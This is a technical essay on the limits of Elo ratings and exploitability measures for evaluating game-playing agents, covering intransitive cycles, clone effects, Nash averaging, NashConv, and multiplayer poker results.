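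The model is easiest to state in odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Alice's odds against Bob are the ratio of their strengths, so the logarithm of her odds is the logarithm of her strength minus the logarithm of his. This makes the model a case of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. A game between Alice and Bob has one input per player, set to 1 for Alice, −1 for Bob and 0 for everyone else. The ratings are the weights that best fit the results, up to a change of scale.

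Elo makes one small correction after each game, whereas a statistician would normally fit all the weights at once, using every game. The usual penalty for a prediction in logistic regression is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The slope of this penalty with respect to Alice's rating is proportional to *E* − *S*, so a step that reduces the penalty is proportional to *S* − *E*, which is Elo's update. Updating after each game works well if the Bradley-Terry model holds. *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) gives conditions under which Elo ratings follow the players' true ratings even as these change.

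The model assumes that some set of numbers, one per player, would give the right probability for every pairing. Updating the ratings carefully cannot make that assumption true. Nor does a player's rating cause the result of a match. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) raises this issue through the question of whether a chess player should look at a low rating before a match and decide to play worse.

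### One result, seen from two sides

Elo also relies on the players having opposed interests. Each game has a single result, and the two sides rank the possible results in opposite order, so if Alice scores *S*, Bob scores 1 − *S*. Their expected scores also add up to 1, as in every row of FIDE's table.

A difference in Elo ratings can only represent two success probabilities that sum to 1. If Alice's rating is 241 points above Bob's, the formula gives her a probability of 0.8 and him 0.2, because swapping the players changes the sign of the difference. If Alice and Bob cook together and each succeeds with probability 0.8, each would need a rating 241 points above the other's, which is impossible.

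### When one number per player is enough

Suppose Alice beats Bob 75% of the time and Bob beats Carol 75% of the time. Each of these win rates means odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 191 points. Alice's rating must then be 382 points above Carol's, which implies odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% win rate. If Alice actually beats Carol 80% of the time, or 99%, no set of ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

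*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities exactly if and only if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. The log-odds of one player beating another then equal the sum of the log-odds along any chain of players linking them.

Elo assumes that the log-odds of winning around any cycle of agents add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is the most extreme violation, because its wins are certain and so have infinite odds. For a finite example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 in each matchup, so the log-odds are all positive and can't add up to zero. If the agents all play each other equally often, they receive the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% chance for every pairing. The ratings don't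 distinguish these agents from three identical players who decide each game by tossing a coin.

These two groups look the same because of how Elo ratings are fitted. Balduzzi and colleagues show that ratings stop moving, on average, when each player's total predicted wins equal their total actual wins. Many different tables share the same totals. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that, as a consequence, Elo ranks players in exactly the same order as their average win rates if pairings are uniformly random and there are enough games. Unlike those averages, the ratings also give a prediction for each pairing.

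Elo's advantage over the plain win rate should therefore appear when some players face harder opponents than others. This is common, since matchmaking systems pair people of similar strength. But failures of the additive rule also distort ratings most in this situation. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that if the log-odds are not additive, there are always two schedules of matches that give the same players different final ratings.

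For example, in the three-agent cycle, if the schedule contains only games between A and B and between B and C, Elo places A about 800 points above B and B about 800 points above C. It then predicts that A will almost never lose to C, although C wins 99% of their games. If the schedule instead contains only games between B and C and between C and A, B has the highest rating. The ratings stabilize under both schedules, so their stability would not alert an evaluator to the problem.

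### A cycle among Go programs

Cycles also occur between serious programs. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) reported one involving AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version usually beat the policy version, the policy version beat an older commercial program named Zen, and Zen usually beat the value version.

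Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight programs (Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo), then looked at the predictions for these three. The last column gives predictions from their own method, multidimensional Elo.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
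| Zen beats value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The policy version has the highest rating because it won every game against Zen, and an Elo rating cannot show that this success was specific to Zen. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same problem in video games, where a player rated 1300 may regularly beat one rated 1500 because the lower-rated player's style counters the other's. Their ratings predict that the lower-rated player would win about 24% of the time.

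How much intransitivity an evaluator finds depends on which agents are compared. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found strong cycles among a varied sample of strategies for Go on a 3×3 board, but not among the AlphaGo agents it examined earlier. Successive versions of one program tend to improve in similar ways, so comparing only those versions can make a game look more transitive than it is. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) played online and found that cycles were strongest in the middle of the rating range. Elo should therefore separate xiangqi novices from experts quite well, but it is less reliable for comparing two players of middling strength.

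Cycles also make progress in self-play hard to judge. As *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out, a new version that beats its predecessor may still lose to an older one. A highly rated player can also lose to an opponent that specializes in beating it, as KataGo's defeats showed.

### Adding a copy changes the ranking

Agents A, B and C from the earlier example each win 99% of games against one opponent and lose 99% against the other, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. An exact copy of C then joins the pool.

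| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.01 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.01 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy of C | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

B now looks best because it beats both copies of C, and A looks worst because it loses to both. No agent has become better or worse at the game. Balduzzi and colleagues use this example to show that average log-odds change from zero for every agent to 1.15 for B and −1.15 for A. Fitting Elo ratings to the same table puts B about 90 points above the average and A about 90 below. These ratings predict that B will beat A 74% of the time, but B wins only 1% of their games.

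A rating method is clone-invariant if adding copies of an agent leaves all ratings unchanged. The idea comes from voting theory, where two similar candidates can split the vote and let a third win. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) traces the criterion to work by Nicolaus Tideman in 1987. In AI research, copies often appear without any intent to manipulate the result. A laboratory may enter dozens of versions of one agent saved during training, or many small variations on one design, in the same tournament.

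Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when there is no cycle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time, already below the actual 90%. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because most games now involve B. A and C both have close results against B, so their Elo ratings move closer together.

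### Multidimensional Elo

Multidimensional Elo keeps the ordinary rating and adds a correction for cycles. In its simplest form, each agent has a rating *r* and a point (*x*, *y*) on a plane, and the predicted log-odds of A against B are

*r*(A) − *r*(B) + *x*(A)*y*(B) − *y*(A)*x*(B).

The extra part changes sign when A and B swap places, so the two win probabilities still add up to 1. The size of this part depends on how far the two points are from the centre and on the angle between them. Giving A, B and C ratings of zero and spacing their points evenly around a circle represents their cycle, with each agent a third of a turn behind the one it beats. With a radius of about 2.3, the formula gives the 99% win rates that Elo could not represent. More complicated cycles need more pairs of coordinates.

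In the Go example, multidimensional Elo predicts the right favourite in all three pairings, and over the eight programs it reduces the overall error in predicted win rates from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because multidimensional Elo uses up to 24 numbers to describe the 28 pairings among the eight programs, while Elo uses eight.

Lanctot and colleagues note that the method does not solve the problem of copies. The rating *r* is still an average over the agents in the table, so duplicating C still raises B's rating and lowers A's. The correction can fix the predictions for individual pairings, but a ranking by *r* will still put B first.

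### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to deal with copies of agents. It treats the table of results as a meta-game in which two players each pick an agent, or a random mixture of agents, and the first player's payoff is the log-odds of its agent beating the other's. This game is symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is zero, and no mixture can beat an equilibrium mixture on average.

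There may be several such mixtures, so Nash averaging selects the one that spreads its weight most evenly, which is always unique. It then scores each agent by its average log-odds against this strongest possible mixture, rather than against everyone in the table.

For A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of 1/3, and all three score zero. After someone copies C, A and B keep their weights of 1/3, C and its copy get 1/6 each, and all four score zero. If one agent has better than even odds against each of the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's score is its log-odds of beating that agent.

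This last property makes the scores unstable. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost exactly even. If C has the slightest edge over A, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If A has the edge instead, it beats both of the others and takes all the weight. B's score then drops from 0 to −1.5 while C's stays close to zero, so C ranks above B despite losing 82% of their games. A handful of results between A and C can decide whether B is joint first or clearly last. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this jump. They prove a weaker form of stability, that the old equilibrium mixture is still hard to beat after a small change in the results.

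Nash averaging also works for agents tested on tasks instead of against each other. One imaginary player chooses agents, and the other chooses the tasks on which those agents do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place, and the researchers concluded that the machines had seemed superior because the selection of games suited them. The tie is less informative than it sounds, because every agent with positive weight in an equilibrium must get the same score.

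Lanctot and colleagues object that the method may judge agents on a few tasks while ignoring most of the data, that it requires comparable scores across tasks, and that it can be very sensitive to which agents take part. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that it takes control away from the evaluator, who may have good reasons to consider some tasks more important. Lanctot and colleagues prefer a related method from voting theory, maximal lotteries. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the agents, and the payoff in the imaginary game is the number of tasks that rank one agent above another minus the number that rank them the other way around. This keeps the protection against copies without needing comparable scores, and evaluators can still give more weight to the tasks they care about.

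### Transitive games that Elo gets wrong

Elo assumes that a game is transitive, meaning that whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. It also assumes that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. Because of this second assumption, Elo can mispredict win rates even in the many games that have few cycles.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that this difference can reverse a ranking. In their example, player 1 beats both of the others by a small margin, and player 2 beats player 3 by a large one. Let the small margin be 55% and the large one 95%:

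| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Player 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Player 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |

The true order is 1, 2, 3, since each player wins more than half its games against every player below it. Elo puts player 2 about 77 points above player 1, which implies a 39% chance that player 1 wins when they meet, but player 1 actually wins 55% of those games. Player 2 gained the extra points by winning a very large share of its games against player 3. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the ratings are for. Player 2 is the better pick to win the most games against this field, and player 1 is the better pick when the top two meet.

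Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength *u* and a consistency *v*. The log-odds of player 1 against player 2 are then

*v*(1) × *v*(2) × (*u*(1) − *u*(2)).

If every consistency is 1, this is ordinary Elo. A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones, while one with low consistency has close games with everybody. Strengths of 1.00, 0.75 and 0 with consistencies of 0.2, 3.9 and 1 reproduce the table above almost exactly, and the strengths are in the right order. The system can also represent a cycle if some consistencies are negative, but the strengths then no longer rank the players.

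They tested the system by hiding 20% of the entries in tables of results from many games and predicting them from the rest. Averaged over the games, it predicted the hidden entries better than multidimensional Elo did, with fewer numbers per player. They also applied it to online games between strong chess players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, its model of chess was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

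An uneven schedule can make Elo rank players in the wrong order, even in a transitive game. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players, where player 2 has a 60% chance of beating player 3 and does at least as well as player 3 against every other opponent. In their schedule, players 2 and 3 never meet. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 plays the strongest player and player 4, and wins 70% of the games against player 4, who is only slightly better than the weakest player. Even with unlimited games, Elo rates player 3 more than 600 points above player 2.

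### Why a wrong model often predicts well

These examples suggest that evaluators should replace Elo with something richer. Tang and colleagues tested that advice on records of eight kinds of contest, including tennis, Scrabble, chess and Go. They first checked whether the Bradley-Terry model was correct. If it is, then once the model has been fitted to half the games, ratings calculated from the other half should not improve its predictions for the games it was fitted to. On most of the datasets they did improve them, and a related test rejected the model on the rest. With up to 12.9 million games in a dataset, though, such a test will detect even a slight departure from the model, so rejection alone doesn't mean the predictions are poor.

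They then had several methods predict each game from the games before it. In the table below, a vector rating gives each player several numbers, like multidimensional Elo. The pairwise method uses the past win rate between the two players. TrueSkill is a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.693.

| Contest | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Vector rating | Pairwise |
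|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 52.5 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Chess | 125.4 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Go | 60.4 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Hearthstone | 4,626.1 | 0.6898 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Methods with one main rating per player do best in tennis, chess and Go. Plain Elo beats only the vector rating, and only in tennis. In chess and Go, the vector rating is slightly better than plain Elo, and TrueSkill beats both. The richer methods do better in Hearthstone, a card game where the "players" are 27 types of deck.

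Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing a method's total error into two parts. One is the error that would remain even with the best possible settings, because the model is wrong. The other is the error that comes from learning those settings from limited data. Richer models reduce the first part but increase the second. The tennis data contain about 190,000 matches between 7,245 players, who could form 26 million pairs. Most pairs never met, so a method that learns about each pair separately has very little data to learn from.

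To isolate the effect of the amount of data, they generated two sets of games, one ten times the size of the other, from the same table of win probabilities between versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. With the larger set, the accuracy lost by having to learn the ratings from games became very small, and the vector rating predicted better than Elo. But on a dataset of people's votes between chatbots, the vector rating was no better than Elo even with over 23,000 comparisons per model, because its best possible fit was hardly better than Elo's.

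For a chess website with hundreds of thousands of members, an Elo-like rating is hard to improve on. A laboratory comparing twenty agents, however, can have every pair play thousands of games, so it has little reason to reduce the table of win rates to one rating per agent before looking for cycles.

### What zero-sum payoffs do and don't provide

People usually take a higher Elo rating to mean a better player, and the gap between two ratings to show how much better. This reading fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, which is a two-player zero-sum game, so zero-sum payoffs are not enough to justify it. The log-odds of winning must also be at least approximately additive among the players being compared, meaning that A's log-odds against C are close to the sum of A's against B and B's against C.

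That reading still requires zero-sum payoffs. When both players can do well in the same match, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a win before using Elo. If the win goes to whoever earned more, which is the obvious choice, the rating measures how often an agent earns more than its partner, regardless of how much the two of them earn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strategy tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. It never earns more than its partner in a match, yet two players who use it earn far more than two who always betray.

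## Why exploitability stops describing an agent outside two-player zero-sum games

Exploitability depends even more than Elo does on the players having opposed interests. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the agent's. When the total payoff can vary, these are different goals, and "how the agent does against its worst opponent" could refer to an opponent pursuing either one.

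### Where the argument breaks

In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both hunters and gives each of them 4 points. Either can catch a hare alone, which gives that hunter 3 points whatever the other does. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
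| Alice hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both players hunt stag, each gets 4, and neither gains by switching alone because hunting hare yields only 3. If both hunt hare, each gets 3, and neither gains by switching alone because a lone stag hunter gets 0. Both profiles are Nash equilibria, but their payoffs differ, so the game has no single value from which to measure a shortfall.

Equilibrium strategies and the safest strategies can also differ. Hunting hare guarantees Alice 3, and no strategy guarantees her more, since Bob can always hunt hare. Hunting stag is part of the better equilibrium but leaves her with 0 if Bob hunts hare. Schmid gives examples of equilibrium strategies that lack the best guarantee, and of strategies with the best guarantee that don't form an equilibrium.

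Finally, strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. If Alice follows the stag equilibrium and Bob follows the hare equilibrium, she gets 0, and each would have done better by matching the other's choice. In a two-player zero-sum game, any such combination would be an equilibrium.

The minimax theorem still holds for Alice's payoffs alone. She can guarantee herself 3, and Bob can prevent her from getting more. But Bob now has his own payoffs, and minimizing Alice's may not maximize his. Suppose both are hunting stag. Bob could cut Alice's payoff from 4 to 0 by switching to hare, but he would lose 1 himself. NashConv counts only what each player could gain by switching, so it is 0. Yet each player's worst-case payoff from hunting stag is 3 less than they could have guaranteed, for a combined shortfall of 6. In a zero-sum game, NashConv would equal the combined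 shortfall. The proof given by Timbers and colleagues uses the fact that one player's game value is minus the other's.

### A score for a pair of strategies

NashConv can still be calculated for any pair of hunters:

| Alice | Bob | Payoffs | Alice's gain from switching | Bob's gain from switching | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
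| Stag | Hare | 0, 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Alice plays the same strategy in the first and last rows, but NashConv is 0 in one and 4 in the other, so NashConv describes the pair of strategies rather than Alice's alone. In a zero-sum game, an evaluator can split NashConv into one part per player, each depending only on that player's strategy, but no such split exists in this game.

This matters when agents play with partners they didn't train with, like the two drivers who had settled on different sides of the road. If one pair of hunters learns through self-play to hunt stag and another pair learns to hunt hare, each pair has a NashConv of 0, but a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter catches nothing.

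MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure this risk as vulnerability, which is the agent's payoff with its training partners minus its lowest payoff against a chosen set of other players. A stag hunter from a successful pair has a vulnerability of 4 if the set includes hare hunters and 0 if it contains only stag hunters, so the evaluator has to state which players are in the set. Low vulnerability also doesn't imply high earnings, since a hare hunter's vulnerability is always 0 but it never makes more than 3.

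The equilibrium selection problem is the difficulty of settling on one equilibrium among several. In the stag hunt, hunting stag can yield a higher payoff, but hunting hare is less risky. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time.

Sometimes no equilibrium is best for everyone. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) gives the example of a couple choosing between opera and football. The wife gets a payoff of 3 if they go to the opera together and 2 if they go to football together, the husband gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they go separately. Either shared outing is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each picks his or her favourite with probability 3/5. This treats the two equally, but they end up apart so often that each averages only 1.2, less than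 the 2 each would get from sharing the outing he or she likes less. NashConv is 0 at all three equilibria, so it can't help the couple choose between them.

### A hostile opponent or a self-interested one?

An evaluator could drop NashConv and go back to testing a single agent against its worst opponent. Outside two-player zero-sum games, however, the opponent that maximizes its own payoff may not be the one that minimizes the agent's. The game of chicken shows the difference. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going.

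| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alice goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A hostile opponent chooses the action that minimizes the agent's payoff. If the agent goes straight, this opponent also goes straight, and the agent gets −10. An agent that swerves gets −1, so swerving is much better by this standard.

A self-interested opponent plays a best response. If the agent goes straight, the opponent swerves, since −1 is better than −10, and the agent gets 1. If the agent swerves, the opponent goes straight and the agent gets −1, so going straight is better by this standard.

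The stag hunt produces the same reversal:

| Agent's strategy | Payoff against a hostile opponent | Payoff against a self-interested best responder |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: stag | 0 | 4 |
| Stag hunt: hare | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken: straight | −10 | 1 |
| Chicken: swerve | −1 | −1 |

Chicken is also an example of the second kind of mismatch that Schmid describes. Swerving gives each driver the best guaranteed payoff, but both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could gain 1 by going straight.

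The hostile reading is well defined because each player has a best guaranteed payoff, and an evaluator can measure how far a strategy's worst case falls below it. In chicken the shortfall is 0 for swerving and 9 for going straight. But the hostile driver accepts a loss of 10 in order to make the other driver crash. The measure is useful if such people exist, or if attackers have motives that the payoff table leaves out.

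*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) discusses a practical case from road traffic. In earlier work, researchers trained vehicles to cause collisions with a self-driving policy, then trained the policy to withstand them. Because a policy that is ideal against such vehicles might drive badly among ordinary ones, the researchers added a training penalty that kept the hardened policy close to the original. Czempin and Gleave also expect agents trained in games with shared gains to be easier to exploit than agents trained in zero-sum games, because they may have learned to cooperate in ways that an adversary can abuse. They didn't test this, as their experiments used only zero-sum games.

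Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) use the self-interested reading in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*. They define exploitability only for zero-sum games. For general-sum games, where different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, they report the agent's raw payoff against a best responder. They also report its payoff against an opponent who makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

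In chicken, an agent that always goes straight scores well against a perfect best responder, because that opponent anticipates this and swerves. But if the opponent fails to swerve one time in five by mistake, the agent averages −1.2, which is worse than any outcome for an agent that swerves. Two agents chosen for their score against a best responder would both go straight and crash.

All of an opponent's best responses leave the agent with the same payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, but in other games the agent's payoff can also depend on which best response the opponent chooses. If an agent in chicken swerves 90% of the time, the opponent averages −0.1 whether it swerves or goes straight, so both actions are best responses. The agent averages 0.1 if the opponent swerves and −1.9 if the opponent goes straight. Milec and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume the opponent breaks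 ties in the agent's favour, which gives 0.1 here, while a more pessimistic evaluator would report −1.9.

### More than two players

Fixing the total payoff does not restore the guarantees when there are more than two players. Adding a third player who makes no decisions can turn any two-player game into a zero-sum one. If a landowner pays whatever the two hunters earn, the three payoffs always add up to zero. Both equilibria remain, and the mismatched pair still has a NashConv of 4, since the landowner has no other action to switch to.

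When all the players make decisions, some of them can also combine against another. MacQueen and Wright describe a game with three players, whom we can call Alice, Bob and Carol. Carol either relaxes or defends, while Alice and Bob each choose whether to attack Carol or the other. If Carol defends, she gets 0. If she relaxes, she loses a point to each player who attacks her. If Alice and Bob both attack Carol, or both attack each other, neither gains a point from the other. But if only one of them attacks Carol, that player is left open and loses a point to the other.

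Suppose Carol relaxes while Alice and Bob attack each other. Everyone gets 0. If Alice alone attacked Carol instead, she would win a point from Carol and lose one to Bob, so she has no reason to switch, and neither does Bob. This is an equilibrium, so its NashConv is 0. But if Alice and Bob both attack Carol, they each gain a point and Carol loses two. Carol could have guaranteed herself 0 by defending, so her equilibrium strategy exposed her to that loss without earning her anything extra.

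NashConv doesn't measure this danger because it is calculated by changing only one player's strategy at a time. *Preference-CFR* (2024), a paper on finding a wider range of game strategies, uses "exploitability" only for two-player games and "NashConv" for games with more players, on the grounds that several players may deviate at once. The separate name is sensible, but NashConv still doesn't account for joint deviations.

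An evaluator who wants the worst case must also decide how closely the opponents can work together. Schmid points out that the calculation is no harder than with two players if a single imaginary player controls all the opponents. MacQueen and Wright instead assume that the opponents can't coordinate their random choices, which can make them less dangerous.

Equilibria are much harder to find in games with three or more players, or in two-player games that aren't zero-sum, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists for these games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* reports that an exact solver found an equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker in 1.1 seconds with a four-card deck, but had not finished after eight hours with five cards.

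### Games that keep some of the guarantees

The zero-sum theory extends in full to strictly competitive games, which are two-player games where any change of strategies, pure or mixed, that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that every such game is a zero-sum game in different units, which textbooks had often stated without proof. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), who prove a more general version, trace the observation to 1957.

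In a strictly competitive game, the players must rank mixed strategies, not just single outcomes, in opposite orders. Suppose a game's outcomes pay (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 3). The players rank these outcomes in opposite orders. But if one player can toss a coin between the first and the last, both average 1.5, which both prefer to (1, 1). Comparing only single outcomes would miss this shared gain. Extending exploitability to strictly competitive games allows payoffs in different units, but it doesn't cover games with any common interest.

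When a two-player game is nearly zero-sum, low regret still limits how much either player can gain by changing strategy alone. Regret is the amount a player could have gained by using the best fixed strategy throughout. In *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Gibson (2013) proved that if the players' payoffs always add up to within *δ* of zero and each player's average regret is at most *ε*, neither can gain more than 2(*ε* + *δ*) by switching alone from the pair's average strategies.

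If *δ* = 0.01 and regret is close to zero, neither player can gain more than about 0.02. If Bob could lower Alice's payoff by 0.05, he would gain at least 0.03, because their payoffs sum to nearly zero, and the bound rules that out. By the same reasoning, no change in Bob's play can lower Alice's payoff by more than about 0.04. The worst-case guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the players' common interest grows.

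With more than two players, part of the theory survives in zero-sum games on networks. Each player uses the same strategy in a separate two-player game against each neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs, and all the players' payoffs always total zero. For example, evaders choose exits while inspectors choose which exits to watch. Cai, Candogan and colleagues proved in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that linear programming finds an equilibrium of such a game efficiently. Their program in effect minimises NashConv. Because the payoffs total zero, NashConv is the sum of what all the players would get from their best responses, and the pairwise structure makes that sum easy to minimise. If the players keep their regret low, their average strategies also converge to an equilibrium.

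But the equilibria don't provide the guarantees they do in two-player zero-sum games. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, Alice must always call heads. She wins a point from Bob if his call matches hers and loses a point to him otherwise. Bob's call also counts in a game with Carol, where he wins a point if their calls match and loses one otherwise. If Carol calls heads, Bob gets 0 whatever he does, because either call wins one game and loses the other. In one equilibrium, Carol calls heads and Bob calls tails, and the payoffs to Alice, Bob and Carol are −1, 0 and 1. In another, Carol still calls heads but Bob tosses a coin, and everyone averages 0. Carol's payoff therefore depends on a choice that doesn't affect Bob's. Her safest strategy is to toss a coin, but no equilibrium includes it. Bob would respond by always calling tails, and Carol would then do better by always calling heads.

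Swapping strategies between equilibria can fail in network games too. Suppose three players sit in a ring, and each tries to match the next player's call and differ from the previous player's, winning or losing one point on each. "All heads" and "all tails" are both equilibria that pay everyone 0. But if one player calls tails while the others call heads, the player trying to match the tails call loses two points and would have won two by also calling tails.

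### How researchers judged multiplayer poker programs

Designers of multiplayer poker programs have no guarantee to aim for and no practical way to calculate an equilibrium, so they have mostly judged their programs by winnings. Gibson's program for three-player limit hold'em, for example, earned its reputation by winning the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

The best-known case is Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em that Brown and Sandholm presented in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Carnegie Mellon University, which created Pluribus with Facebook, describes two experiments in which the program came out ahead. In one, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, two leading professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each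 played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus.

Facebook estimated that its program won about $5 a hand against the five professionals, if each chip were worth a dollar. Corrected for luck, its win rate was 48 thousandths of a big blind per game, close to the 50 that strong professionals aim for. The standard error was 25, so even 10,000 hands left a wide range of plausible win rates. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that the best two-player programs had won at a somewhat higher rate, though they faced different opponents in a different game.

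These experiments measure how well Pluribus does against particular people. The one with five copies is also relevant to NashConv. If six copies played each other and took every seat equally often, each would break even. A professional who replaces one copy is the only player deviating from the program's strategy, so any winnings would have been a lower bound on what one player could gain by deviating. Elias and Ferguson lost, so their results gave no useful bound. They found no profitable deviation, but one may still exist, as KataGo's defeats showed. Neither experiment tested whether two players could profit by cooperating against the program.

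Pluribus's success doesn't show whether equilibrium play is good in multiplayer games, because nobody knows how close its strategy is to an equilibrium. Ganzfried and colleagues tested this in three-player Kuhn poker, for which earlier researchers had found an infinite family of exact equilibria. They played one of these strategies against ten programs that students had written for a class, using methods from neural networks to hand-written rules. Every group of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, and each seat was dealt the same cards across the orders. The equilibrium strategy finished first with 281,000 chips. The best student program won 254,000, and the worst lost 956,000.

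This is good evidence that equilibrium play can do well without a guarantee, but it comes from one small game, and some of the opponents were very weak. Ganzfried and colleagues also chose their equilibrium carefully. Earlier work had singled it out because it has the best worst-case payoff when the other players also follow equilibria from the same family. A second strategy that met this standard did equally well, so the tournament shows little about how a less cautious choice would have done.

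MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation for why self-play works in multiplayer poker. They prove that a strategy learned by self-play has low vulnerability if the game is close to a network of two-player constant-sum games and the players' strategies are close to an equilibrium in each of those two-player games, not just in the game as a whole. Carol's game fails the second condition. In her two-player game with Carol, Alice has an obvious reason to attack, and only the threat from Bob stops her.

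MacQueen and Wright checked these conditions in three-player Leduc poker, using strategies from many separate runs of a self-play algorithm. Both conditions held closely, and the theoretical limit on vulnerability was on average about 2.5 times the largest loss observed when strategies from different runs played each other. The conditions held much less well in a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where self-play strategies do badly with unfamiliar partners. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that skilled play in multiplayer hold'em resembles Leduc in this respect, but that game is too large for them to check. Their Leduc result also covers only opponents that were trained in the same way and were not trying to collude.

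### NashConv as a test of stability

NashConv is still a useful test of whether a strategy profile is stable, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduced a widely used software library for game research, defines NashConv for any number of players and presents it as a common way to track how quickly an algorithm approaches equilibrium. Checking a proposed equilibrium requires only a best response for each player, with the other players' strategies held fixed, even though finding an equilibrium may be very hard.

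Such checks can correct mistaken beliefs about algorithms. Earlier researchers had concluded that counterfactual regret minimization, a standard self-play method, didn't get close to equilibrium in three-player Leduc poker, because a player could still gain 0.130 by switching from the strategies it produced. MacQueen and Wright reran it and found that no player could gain more than 0.017.

The test also suits a designer who controls a whole system and wants to know whether participants will follow the rules. If traffic engineers propose a convention for a junction and its NashConv is 0, no driver gains by breaking it alone. NashConv describes a profile instead of an agent, but that doesn't matter here because the engineers are proposing a profile.

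A NashConv of zero means the same thing in any units, but positive values depend on the units, as does any sum over different players' payoffs. Multiplying Bob's payoffs in the stag hunt by 100 raises the NashConv of the mismatched pair from 4 to 103. Some researchers report the largest single gain instead of the sum, but its positive values depend on the units too.

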